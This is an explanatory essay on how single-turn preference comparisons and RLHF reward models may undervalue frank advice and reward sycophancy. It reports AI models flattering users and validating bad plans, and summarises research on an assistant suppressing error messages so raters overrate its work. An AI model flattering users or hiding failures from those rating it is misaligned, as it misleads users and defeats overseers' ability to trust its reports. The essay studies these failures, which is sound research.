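# Do single-turn preference comparisons undervalue AI behaviour whose benefits come later?

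## How a single-turn comparison works and what it does not record

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train and rank them partly on single-turn comparisons, in which a human rater reads a user's message and two possible responses, then picks the better one before anything further happens. Training on these comparisons assumes that people's preferences in the moment are a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this assumption consequential in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. It does no harm for many requests. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reject it for personal advice but accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding, summarisation and retrieval. The doubt concerns answers that are unwelcome or laborious at first but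 useful later.

Suppose a user plans to put $40,000 of savings into an online shop for handmade lunch boxes and asks an assistant for its opinion. Her plan works only if one visitor in five buys something. One response calls the idea fresh, praises her energy and offers five tips for the launch. The other says that most online shops sell to two or three visitors in a hundred, that at that rate she would run out of money within months, and that she could test demand with a small batch first. A rater with only a minute could easily pick the encouraging response because it is friendly and full of things to do, while the rater would have to look up a sales rate to see the point of the frank one. The frank response would serve her better if the sales figure is right. A careful rater might pick it too, but how often raters do so is an empirical question.

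After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, users reported responses much like the encouraging one. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) lists some of these reports, including praise for a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick". According to VentureBeat, the assistant called this idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, instead says that an assistant critiquing a user's work should be "a firm sounding board".

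### From one choice to a trained assistant

In the notation of *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), the record of a comparison consists of a prompt x, two responses y₁ and y₂, and a preference label z, which is 1 if the rater prefers the first response and 0 if the rater prefers the second. In the lunch-box shop example, the record is her message, the two answers and a 1 or 0.

Many rating interfaces collect more than a choice between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes five- and eight-step scales on which raters mark how much better one response is, but even some developers who used the finer scale reduced the ratings to a binary signal before training on them. In a long conversation, raters normally label only the last response. The label is also relative, so it doesn't show whether either response was correct.

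The developer then uses a large set of labels to train a reward model, usually a language model with an added output that gives each response to a prompt a single number. The standard link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P is the probability that a rater picks response A over response B. r(A) and r(B) are the two responses' scores for the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which converts the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If the encouraging response scores one point above the frank one, σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that about 73 out of 100 raters will choose it. With a two-point lead, about 88 will.

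Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the model already scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower, which leads to a larger correction.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the reward model as a proxy and not as an absolute measure of value. The formula also has no term for time. It can be fitted to labels from raters who waited a year to see what happened to the shop, or to labels from raters who had only finished reading. What r measures depends on what the raters could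 consider when they chose, which in a single-turn comparison is the text on the screen and any consequences they can guess.

In the last step, the assistant writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The standard recipe described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nobody reads most of the responses that it rewards. If raters favoured encouragement over frankness in the labelled pairs, the reward model can apply that preference to essays, quarrels and business plans that no rater saw.

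Besides RLHF, developers now train assistants on tasks where a program can check the answer and on preference labels that other AI models produce. Outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also describe human feedback as still central, and add that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. Any bias in single-turn comparisons is therefore one of several influences on an assistant.

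Repeated requests show most clearly what a single-turn comparison leaves out. Anderson and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. On any one evening, "They're probably just busy" is a fair answer. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the situation. No label would count that delay against the answer, because each rater sees only one evening.

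### Who does the rating

Professional annotators supply much of the data for the most popular models. They follow written instructions and often read conversations in which they have no stake, so an annotator who picks the encouraging response is not risking their own savings. This distance has an advantage, because any flattery in the response is aimed at someone else. Lambert raises the open question of whether people should label responses to their own prompts, since this could encourage sycophancy.

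Users make comparisons too. On the public site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better. Cai and Li observe that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but that nobody controls how carefully they choose. The lunch-box user would know far more about her finances than any annotator, but she would still have to vote before opening the shop.

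With a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the user judges a single response instead of comparing two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists binary critique and binary comparison as separate types of feedback. A thumbs-down on the frank response would show that the user disliked it, but not that she would have chosen the encouraging one.

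The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that training on immediate approval can make a model flatter users, but weaker evidence about comparisons in particular. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery in part to a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The episode still casts some doubt on comparisons, because OpenAI's user tests include side-by-side preferences among their measures, and those tests looked positive before the launch.

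### Three behaviours with a delayed benefit

Delayed-benefit behaviour is a response that makes the user less comfortable or takes their time or effort now, and is meant to leave them better off later. Such a response may still bring no benefit.

The frank response to the business plan is an example of honest disagreement. The opposite is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or affirming the user when the facts or the situation do not warrant it. Praise for a sound plan is not sycophancy, and neither is sympathy for someone whose plan has just collapsed. Anderson and colleagues similarly define the term as unjustified agreement or endorsement, to distinguish emotional support from endorsement of the user's beliefs or intentions.

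Declining a request can also have a delayed benefit. For example, a user asks for a schedule for coming off a prescribed antidepressant in three days. The assistant declines, explains that stopping abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and suggests asking the prescriber for a slower taper. The user may avoid two weeks of symptoms as a result. The definition covers a refusal only if the user benefits from it. If an assistant declines to help someone read a partner's private messages, the partner benefits, and a low rating may accurately reflect the user's own interests.

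In the remaining case, the assistant lets a learner struggle. A pupil asks for the solution to 3x + 7 = 22, and the assistant asks which operation would remove the 7 from the left-hand side. Teachers use the term scaffolding for hints, questions and partial steps that help a learner reach an answer without giving it away. The pupil finishes later than a classmate who was told "x = 5". The hoped-for benefit is a better result on a transfer test, which sets a new problem that needs the same method.

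### Approval, endorsement and outcome

Whether any of these responses was good for the user depends partly on what one measures, and when.

- Immediate approval is how a person rates a response on reading it or at the end of the conversation.
- Later endorsement is how the same person rates it after acting on it or after time has passed.
- A measured outcome is a result that someone records independently of the person's opinion of the response, such as a test score or whether a purchase met a stated need.

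A single-turn comparison captures the first of these, and when an annotator makes it, the approval is not even the user's own.

Suppose the lunch-box user receives the encouraging response. She likes it, spends her savings and closes the shop after eight months. Her approval was high, but the outcome, judged by her accounts, was bad. She may later wish the assistant had warned her, or she may still endorse the response, blaming a slow winter and saying that the assistant was the only one to believe in her.

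Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found that some users sent partners or relatives messages the assistant had drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others acted on conspiracy theories that the assistant had validated, and most of them kept believing the theories, even though the consequences included lost money and damaged relationships. Both kinds of case were very rare, and the researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up at above-baseline rates to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

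People can also approve of a conversation that has a poor outcome, even without any dramatic mistake. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment from the economic research network CESifo, in which half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days. The participants thought the conversations went well, but they may have ended up lonelier. People can also follow advice without benefiting from it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) described a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who had discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice, but their well-being did not improve.

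### What counts as undervaluation

A comparison undervalues a response if raters prefer the other one, but that preference would reverse or shrink if they knew the later consequences. If 30 of 100 raters choose the frank response when they first read it, and 70 would choose it after learning how each course of action turned out, the preference reverses. If only 45 would, the preference shrinks, and the original labels still undervalued the frank response, even though most raters would still prefer the other one. The frank response's Bradley–Terry score starts 0.85 points behind, and would be 0.85 ahead after the reversal or 0.20 behind after the smaller shift. The bias is systematic only if such shifts run in the same direction across many comparisons.

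Careless rating is a separate problem from undervaluation. In Cai and Li's model, a user picks a given response with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2), where p is the share of the whole population that prefers it and η, between 0 and 1, is the user's attentiveness. If 30% of the population prefers the frank response, a fully attentive user (η = 1) picks it 30% of the time and a half-attentive user (η = 0.5) picks it 40% of the time, so inattention moves choices closer to chance. Filtering out inattentive users, as Cai and Li propose, would make the data less noisy, but it would not remove undervaluation, because the remaining users would mark the frank response down more consistently.

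Some responses would deserve a low rating even if the rater knew what happened next. The frank reply would have been one if it had sneered at the user, and so would a refusal to discuss her plan because business is risky. Another would be a tutor's reply that answered a question about the spelling of one word with five guiding questions.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had 178 people with experience of giving advice rank replies to personal problems twice, once by what the advice seeker would want now and once by what would help that person make progress, even if it was less comforting. Some replies came from models that the researchers had trained to imitate human advice. These models challenged people more than the original model did, but often badly. Where the human adviser had challenged constructively, an automated judge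 classed 57 to 68% of the imitation models' replies as harsh and offering no way forward. Raters placed each imitation model above the original in only about a quarter of rankings, and the share was almost the same when they ranked by longer-term help. This is the pattern to expect if the advice was bad, but it is not conclusive, because the raters were predicting longer-term help and nobody observed it.

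Some users know their shop's chances, prefer an encouraging reply anyway, and would still prefer it after the shop had closed. Knowing the consequences would not change their preference, so under this definition the label did not undervalue anything, even if they lost money. Sharma and colleagues say their own approval data could similarly reflect a robust wish to defer to the assistant.

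## Why a rater can miss a benefit that comes later

A rater can prefer the worse response without being careless. It is enough that the later consequences count for less in the rater's choice than they will in the user's life. A simple model makes this precise. Let i be the value a response has for the user at once and d the value it has later. The response is worth i + d in all, but the rater acts on

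i + w·d

where w is the weight that the later value gets. At w = 1 the rater counts a later benefit in full, and at w = 0 the rater ignores it.

Suppose the frank response to the lunch-box plan is 2 points worse than the encouraging one now, because it disappoints her, and 4 points better later, because it saves most of her money, making it 2 points better overall. If the rater gives the later benefit a weight of w, the frank response's perceived lead is −2 + 4w, which is positive only if w exceeds 0.5. The logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model converts that lead into the share of comparisons the frank response wins.

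| Weight w | Frank response's lead | Comparisons it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 88% |
| 0.75 | +1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | −1 | 27% |
| 0 | −2 | 12% |

The points are invented, but they illustrate how a rater can consider the future and still get the order wrong by giving it only a quarter of the weight it deserves.

We can't infer w, the weight raters give the future, from the labels alone, because raters would also choose the frank response 27% of the time if they weighed the future in full and correctly judged the response to be 1 point worse overall. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to find out what happened later.

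### What more labels cannot fix

If every rater has a weight of 0.25, the frank response's share will usually be within 9 percentage points of 27% in a sample of 100 labels, and within 1 percentage point in a sample of 10,000. More labels make the estimate more precise but don't correct the raters' bias. The reward model still learns that the frank response is 1 point worse, when it is 2 points better.

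Rater errors average out as labels accumulate if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but a lasting shift in one direction remains, even if every rater works alone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) sets out this condition in addressing a different concern, that stressful working conditions change what annotators reward.

Adding some far-sighted raters only partly helps. If half the raters have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 0.25, the frank response wins 57% of comparisons. The reward model then scores it 0.3 points higher than the alternative, instead of 2.

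There is some evidence that errors in real preference data do not cancel out. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets tended in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those judgements concerned harm, so we cannot infer from them whether raters neglect later benefits.

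A low weight does damage even when the right response still wins. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised case with unlimited labels, where the raters' bias is the only remaining source of error. In the standard formula they use, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is its reward score and β is how strongly training favours higher scores, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With only two kinds of response, training multiplies the odds of the frank one by e^(β × lead).

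Suppose the model gives the frank response 20% of the time before training, and β is 1. With the correct lead of 2 points, the share rises to 65%. At w = 0.75, the lead is 1 point and the share rises to only 40%. Nearly three in four raters still chose the frank response in the second case, so checking which response won would not reveal a problem, but the trained assistant would still flatter this user more often than not. A small lead is also easier to outweigh. If the encouraging response had a friendlier layout worth 1.5 points, it would overcome a lead of 1 point but not 2.

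Biased labels do the most harm when the model was undecided or already inclined to flatter before training. After training on a lead of −1, a model that had given the frank response 99% of the time would still give it 97% of the time, whereas the model that began at 20% would drop to 8%.

### Where a low weight comes from

Often the rater doesn't know the outcome. Suppose warnings like the one in the frank response are right one time in four, and a rater can't tell which ones. A sensible rater would credit each warning with a quarter of the 4 points, which is the same as giving the correct warnings a weight of 0.25.

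This kind of ignorance is less harmful than it looks. Of 100 such warnings, 25 have an overall value of 2 points each, and the other 75 have a value of −2 each because they hurt and bring no benefit. The average is −1, the same as the lead the rater gives every warning. The rater scores each sound warning 3 points too low and each groundless one 1 point too high, so the errors cancel across the 100. But the labels don't distinguish sound warnings from groundless ones, so training on them cannot teach the assistant to give only the sound ones.

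The bias becomes systematic when raters' forecasts are wrong on average. If three warnings in four are right and raters still assume one in four, they undervalue warnings by 2 points overall. Raters seem to look ahead when they judge. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, draw on research in cognitive psychology to argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it is likely to continue. Their preference can flip if they imagine a worse continuation. A rater will favour encouraging the lunch-box user if they picture her learning a great deal from her first shop, but not if they picture her in debt. Raters can also overestimate later benefits. A rater who believes that harsh advice builds character gives it more later value than it has, which puts w above 1.

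Raters sometimes mispredict a reply's later effects because they overlook evidence in the text. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), lay raters looked for specific behaviours in replies to people seeking emotional support, including endorsement of the person's view of the situation. Their majority vote caught only 60% of the cases of endorsement that two experts had both identified. Ratings of helpfulness did not reliably reflect differences in these behaviours either. This shows that raters can miss a feature of a reply, but not how much harm the feature does, because the experts judged only the text and not what happened to people afterwards.

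A rater may also know what will happen and care less about it because it is far off. Someone who cares 15% less for each month of delay gives an effect eight months away 0.27 times the weight of an immediate one. This discounting is not undervaluation, since the rater already knows the consequences. But it is harder to defend in an annotator than in a user, because the annotator is discounting someone else's savings.

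Finally, the response can make the rater too optimistic. The encouraging reply moves straight on to launch tips, which suggests that the launch is a good idea, and it doesn't prompt the rater to check the usual sales rate. This error can grow during training, because the assistant learns to write whatever raises the rater's expectations.

### Early work on raters who cannot see everything

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied that last problem in a setting where the part users couldn't see had already happened. ChatGPT had begun to use web pages and software tools out of users' sight, and users were still rating the results.

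In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the second installation fails, the log contains no message about it, and the rater cannot tell whether the assistant hid an error or never tried to install the software. A rater who thinks hiding errors is unlikely will prefer the clean log to one that shows an error, and the training will reward hiding errors.

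Lang and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons would not remove this problem. If the same events always produce the same log, RLHF favours the behaviour that looks best given what the rater believes about the unseen part. Whenever that behaviour is worse than the best available, it has at least one of two faults. Under deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the result by more than they would with the best behaviour. Under overjustification, the assistant gives up real value so that the rater underestimates the result less. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work, which informs the supervisor but leaves no time to plan.

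For advice, deceptive inflation would be the reply that makes the shop sound safer than it is. Overjustification would be a frank reply with so many supporting statistics that the user stops reading before the suggestion to test demand.

The same paper describes a special case in which a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves would give correct feedback without seeing anything, much like the rater above who knew that one warning in four is right. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. Training also keeps changing how the assistant behaves, so a rater's estimate of how often its warnings are right can go out of date.

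The researchers tried a partial remedy by building the rater's beliefs into the learning procedure. In four tests on toy problems with a simulated rater, the corrected procedure found the best behaviour in three and the standard procedure found it in none, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The remedy requires the developer to know what raters believe. Even that is not enough in some problems, because two very different aims would lead the rater to make identical choices.

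### Tracing a late result to one response

Developers could wait to see what happens instead of relying on forecasts. Suppose they learn that the lunch-box user consulted the assistant 40 times over eight months and then closed her shop. The first encouraging reply might have caused the loss, or a later one about signing a lease, or a supplier's bankruptcy. In reinforcement learning, credit assignment is the problem of dividing responsibility for a late result among the actions that came before it. Lowering the score of all 40 replies would penalise a good answer about sales tax along with the bad advice.

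Comparing users can separate the effects, but it takes a lot of users. Suppose users' outcomes vary with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect from one kind of reply, a developer would need about 100 users who received that kind of reply and 100 who did not. For a 0.4-point effect, each group would need about 10,000 users. A single-turn label doesn't require this comparison between users, because the rater says directly which response was better.

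Anderson and colleagues argue that this convenience shapes what assistants learn. As the horizon lengthens, feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training moves towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement or perceived helpfulness. One answer is to collect signals between the response and the late outcome. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours at different known horizons instead of a single positive or negative reaction. Developers can then reward some behaviours and penalise others. Anderson and colleagues point out that techniques for spreading credit over earlier turns do not determine which late outcome is worth pursuing, so the developer still has to decide.

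### The case for judging one turn at a time

One turn can be enough to capture a later benefit if raters judge a response by where it leads. The best support for this idea comes from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022). Most earlier work assumed that people who compare two short stretches of behaviour add up the reward collected in each. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead respond to regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

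They illustrate the difference with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. The other has just escaped a crash with a scrape. If we count only what has happened so far, the first car is doing better because it has no scrape, but most people would prefer to be in the second.

When actions have predictable results, regret is

regret = V(start) − (reward so far + V(end))

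V(start) and V(end) are the most points anyone could still achieve from the start and the end of the stretch. Suppose the lunch-box user could achieve at most 8 points when she asks her question. The frank response loses her 1 point now but lets her achieve up to 9 afterwards, so its regret is 0. The encouraging response gains her 1 point now but lets her achieve at most 5 afterwards, so its regret is 2. In the model, raters who respond to regret (w = 1) choose the frank response 88% of the time, while raters who add up the reward so far (w = 0) choose it 12% of the time.

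To find out which account fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and every move had a small cost. The workers drove the van and then compared pairs of short routes. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

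Regret predicted these choices better than reward so far, with an average prediction loss of 0.57 against 0.62. A coin toss would score 0.69. The regret model typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57%, and the reward-so-far model about 54%. The gap is modest, but where the routes ended clearly mattered. When the difference in reward so far was held constant, people still tended to favour the route that left the van better placed, in the groups of comparisons large enough to test.

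A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), applied the idea to chatbots. Developers usually train an assistant as if each reply were a separate task with no future. This looks short-sighted for a conversation, and if developers read single-reply labels as immediate reward, the labels give no guidance on how much the future should count. But if the labels reflect regret, the reward model has instead learned what the researchers call the optimal advantage, which is how far each reply falls below the best one in its long-run effect. The frank response would score 0 and the encouraging one −2. Picking the highest-scoring reply at every turn is then the best long-term policy, and the training doesn't need to account for later effects separately because the raters' labels already do.

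The argument is sound, but it depends on the raters. Knox and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that the regret model assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less true where they lack expertise. The delivery players had learned the rules and the prices, and could see every sheep on the map. An annotator reading about a lunch-box shop has much less to go on when judging what will happen later, though an experienced teacher rating a tutor's hint may have more. Developers could try to improve raters' foresight, and the 2023 paper recommends research on ways to influence how people form their preferences.

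Even a rater with perfect foresight could miss harm that builds up through repetition, because V(end) is the value if everything afterwards goes as well as it can. For the user who asks every evening whether her romantic interest is just busy, one more soothing answer does almost no harm if tomorrow's answer will be frank, but much more if tomorrow's will be soothing too. Kim and colleagues use a version of regret that values each step by the behaviour that actually follows it. To apply that standard, a rater would have to know how the assistant will answer on all the other evenings.

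### Two reasons the bias may be small

The frank response's immediate penalty of 2 points represents the user's disappointment, which an annotator does not share. If the annotator applies a penalty of only half a point, the frank response wins more often than not whenever w exceeds 0.125, and at w = 0.25 it wins 62% of comparisons instead of 27%. But w could also be lower for an annotator, who is a stranger and knows less about the user's finances. At w = 0.1, with the half-point penalty, the frank response would win slightly under half the time.

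Nobody has shown which effect is larger. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce a more sycophantic assistant than independent raters do, but did not test this. Their reason has more to do with users' beliefs than with hurt feelings. A user who wrongly thinks that one visitor in five will buy a lunch box is likely to reject a response that corrects the estimate, while an independent rater may not share the mistake. They also note that a rater can favour a supportive answer for the user's sake without believing it.

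The other reason is that a comparison puts the two responses side by side. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments in which people favoured one option when they saw both together and the other when they saw each alone. In one experiment, participants said what salary they would pay two programmers. One had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw only one candidate offered the high scorer more ($32,700 against $26,800), while people who saw both offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200).

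Hsee and colleagues attribute this to how easy each quality is to judge on its own. Students know what a 4.9 means, but few people know whether 70 programs is a lot until they see a candidate with 10. In an earlier study (Hsee, 1998), people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets judged the set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than the set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

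The later value of a response is hard to judge, but seeing an alternative can help, so raters who compare two responses will probably give it more weight than users who click a thumbs-up button. A user who sees only the encouraging reply has no reason to wonder about sales rates, while a rater who sees both replies will notice that only one gives a figure.

Seeing two options side by side helps only where the text contains a clue. Participants could see that the experienced programmer had written 70 programs, and they knew that more was better. But nothing in the text shows what will happen to the shop, so a rater who doubts the sales figure will learn little from seeing it beside a list of launch tips. A comparative judgment isn't necessarily more accurate, either. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, points out that the experiments leave open whether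 either way of judging is reliable. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, participants judged ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. When they saw two settlements together, 75% found $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour more acceptable than $500 each. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. The extra $100 was easier to appreciate side by side, but a person who accepted it would still have a neighbour who got $200 more.

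## What preference data and reward models show

Real preference labels favour responses that agree with the user, but the effect is small, and the same labels also favour truthful responses. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in comparisons Anthropic had already collected, then examined them in a reward model and in training. The assistants they studied are several generations old, but few later studies have followed the bias through so many steps.

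### What the labels reward

The researchers sampled 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response was stronger on each of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then predicted the human rater's choice from those judgments:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A is stronger on a feature, −1 if B is, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is that feature's weight, estimated from the raters' choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the difference between the two scores split into 23 parts. It predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about the same as a large reward model trained on the same data.

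No single feature changed the probability that a response would be chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. In the lunch-box case, the encouraging response would gain from agreeing with the user and the frank one from being true. If agreement and truth had equal weight, they would cancel out, and the choice would depend on other features such as friendliness or structure.

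The agreement feature covers more than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which response better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so both a vegetarian recipe for a vegetarian and praise for a doomed business would count. Nobody asked the users whether they felt flattered, either. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found the same gap throughout the research they reviewed, which did not evaluate how people perceive responses that researchers call sycophantic.

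An effect of 6 percentage points can still matter after training. A response that wins 56% of comparisons has a lead of 0.24 points in reward. Under the idealised training formula from the previous section, a kind of response that the model gave half the time before training would rise to 56% at β = 1, 77% at β = 5 and 92% at β = 10.

Raters also give little weight to errors that are hard to find. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of online workers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Workers agreed closely on refusals, which are easy to see, but less closely on factual errors, which take effort to check.

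The same researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either confidently or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed more factual errors in the confident texts. They also thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but this doesn't show which caused the other, since better answers may simply sound more confident. The workers scored responses rather than choosing between two, but the results suggest that an honest "I'm not sure" can lower a response's accuracy rating.

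### From the labels to the reward model

To see whether a reward model would learn the bias, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers compared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user against two truthful replies, one that only corrected the mistake and one that also explained it.

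The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. But a bare correction is a poor answer even when it is true, because it gives the user no reason to believe it. The explained correction usually beat the persuasive reply. The persuasive reply came close to even only on the hardest misconceptions, the ones Claude 2 found most plausible, where it won 45% of the time. The frank reply to the lunch-box user is more like an explained correction, since it gives a typical sales rate and its implications.

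People showed a similar pattern. Five crowdworkers compared each persuasive reply with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up and had trouble telling which reply was true. Wounded pride does not explain their mistakes, because they did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

A worker who learned the facts would probably switch to the correction, so this is close to undervaluation. However, the facts were already fixed when the worker chose. The experiment shows that raters can miss a benefit that is hard to see, but not how they treat one that has not happened yet.

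### What optimisation does with the bias

In best-of-N selection, a developer draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires no further training. A larger N selects more strongly for responses that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose an assistant gives a frank response 20% of the time and an encouraging one otherwise. If the reward model always scores frank responses higher, the top-scoring of N responses is frank whenever at least one of them is, which happens 36% of the time at N = 2 and 83% at N = 8. If it always scores encouraging responses higher, the frank share falls to 4% at N = 2 and almost zero at N = 8. If its scores favour neither kind, the share stays at 20% for any N.

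Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses per prompt. Selection made the assistant less likely to change its answers to suit the user's beliefs or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that higher approval always brings more flattery. But the researchers got even less sycophantic responses when they showed the same reward model a conversation that opened with the user asking for the truth, so its ordinary scores gave honesty less weight than they could have.

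In a harder test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception. When the Claude 2 reward model chose the best response, about 75% of its choices for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. With a perfect judge that always chose a truthful response if there was one, the figure was about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a sycophantic response above an available truthful one.

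Reinforcement learning also gave mixed results. During Claude 2's training, the assistant became more likely to praise work that the user said they liked and to repeat the user's mistakes about poems. An older model also became more likely to praise such work and to give answers that matched the user's beliefs, but it showed no clear trend in repeating mistakes.

One reason for the mixed results is that strong optimisation depends on the highest-scoring responses of each kind as well as the averages. Shapira and colleagues show that a few flattering responses with very high scores can reverse the direction of training. Suppose every frank response scores 1, while 95% of encouraging responses score 0 and the other 5% are charming enough to score 5. The encouraging responses average only 0.25, so a developer who checked only the averages would expect training to make the assistant franker.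 If 20% of responses are frank at the start, light training (β = 0.2) raises that share to 22%, but stronger training (β = 1) cuts it to 7.5%, because the exponential in the training formula magnifies the few scores of 5.

Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement with a false belief above a correction. The gap between the two scores changed the assistant's behaviour in every set-up they tried. The direction of the gap predicted whether the assistant became more or less sycophantic.

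### Sycophancy that comes from elsewhere

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which points to a source other than the reward model. Recent work on open models supports this. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families. Some were base models, trained only to predict text. Others had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and some had also been trained on preferences.

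The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how far the claim moved the model towards B separately from how confident the model was in its original answer. A confident model can look independent even if the claim moves it as far as it moves a less confident one. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the user's answer 30%, so its own answer leads by log(0.60/0.30), or 0.7. For a second model that gives them 95% and 2%, the lead is 3.9. If the claim reduces both leads by 2, only the first model changes its answer.

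Every base model deferred to claims in the question, and deferred more to a professor than to a source described as unreliable. Base models are not trained on preference labels, so the labels cannot have caused this. But when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every later version dropped correct answers more often than its base model did.

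Some of those later versions had been through supervised fine-tuning but not yet preference training. Preference comparisons therefore can't be the only reason that assistants back down, although the example answers used in fine-tuning may reflect the same taste for agreeable replies. The evidence on timing also conflicts, since Yao and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Blank and colleagues, in which backing down increased mainly during preference training. Yao and colleagues' own tests used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, which differ greatly from advice about a shop.

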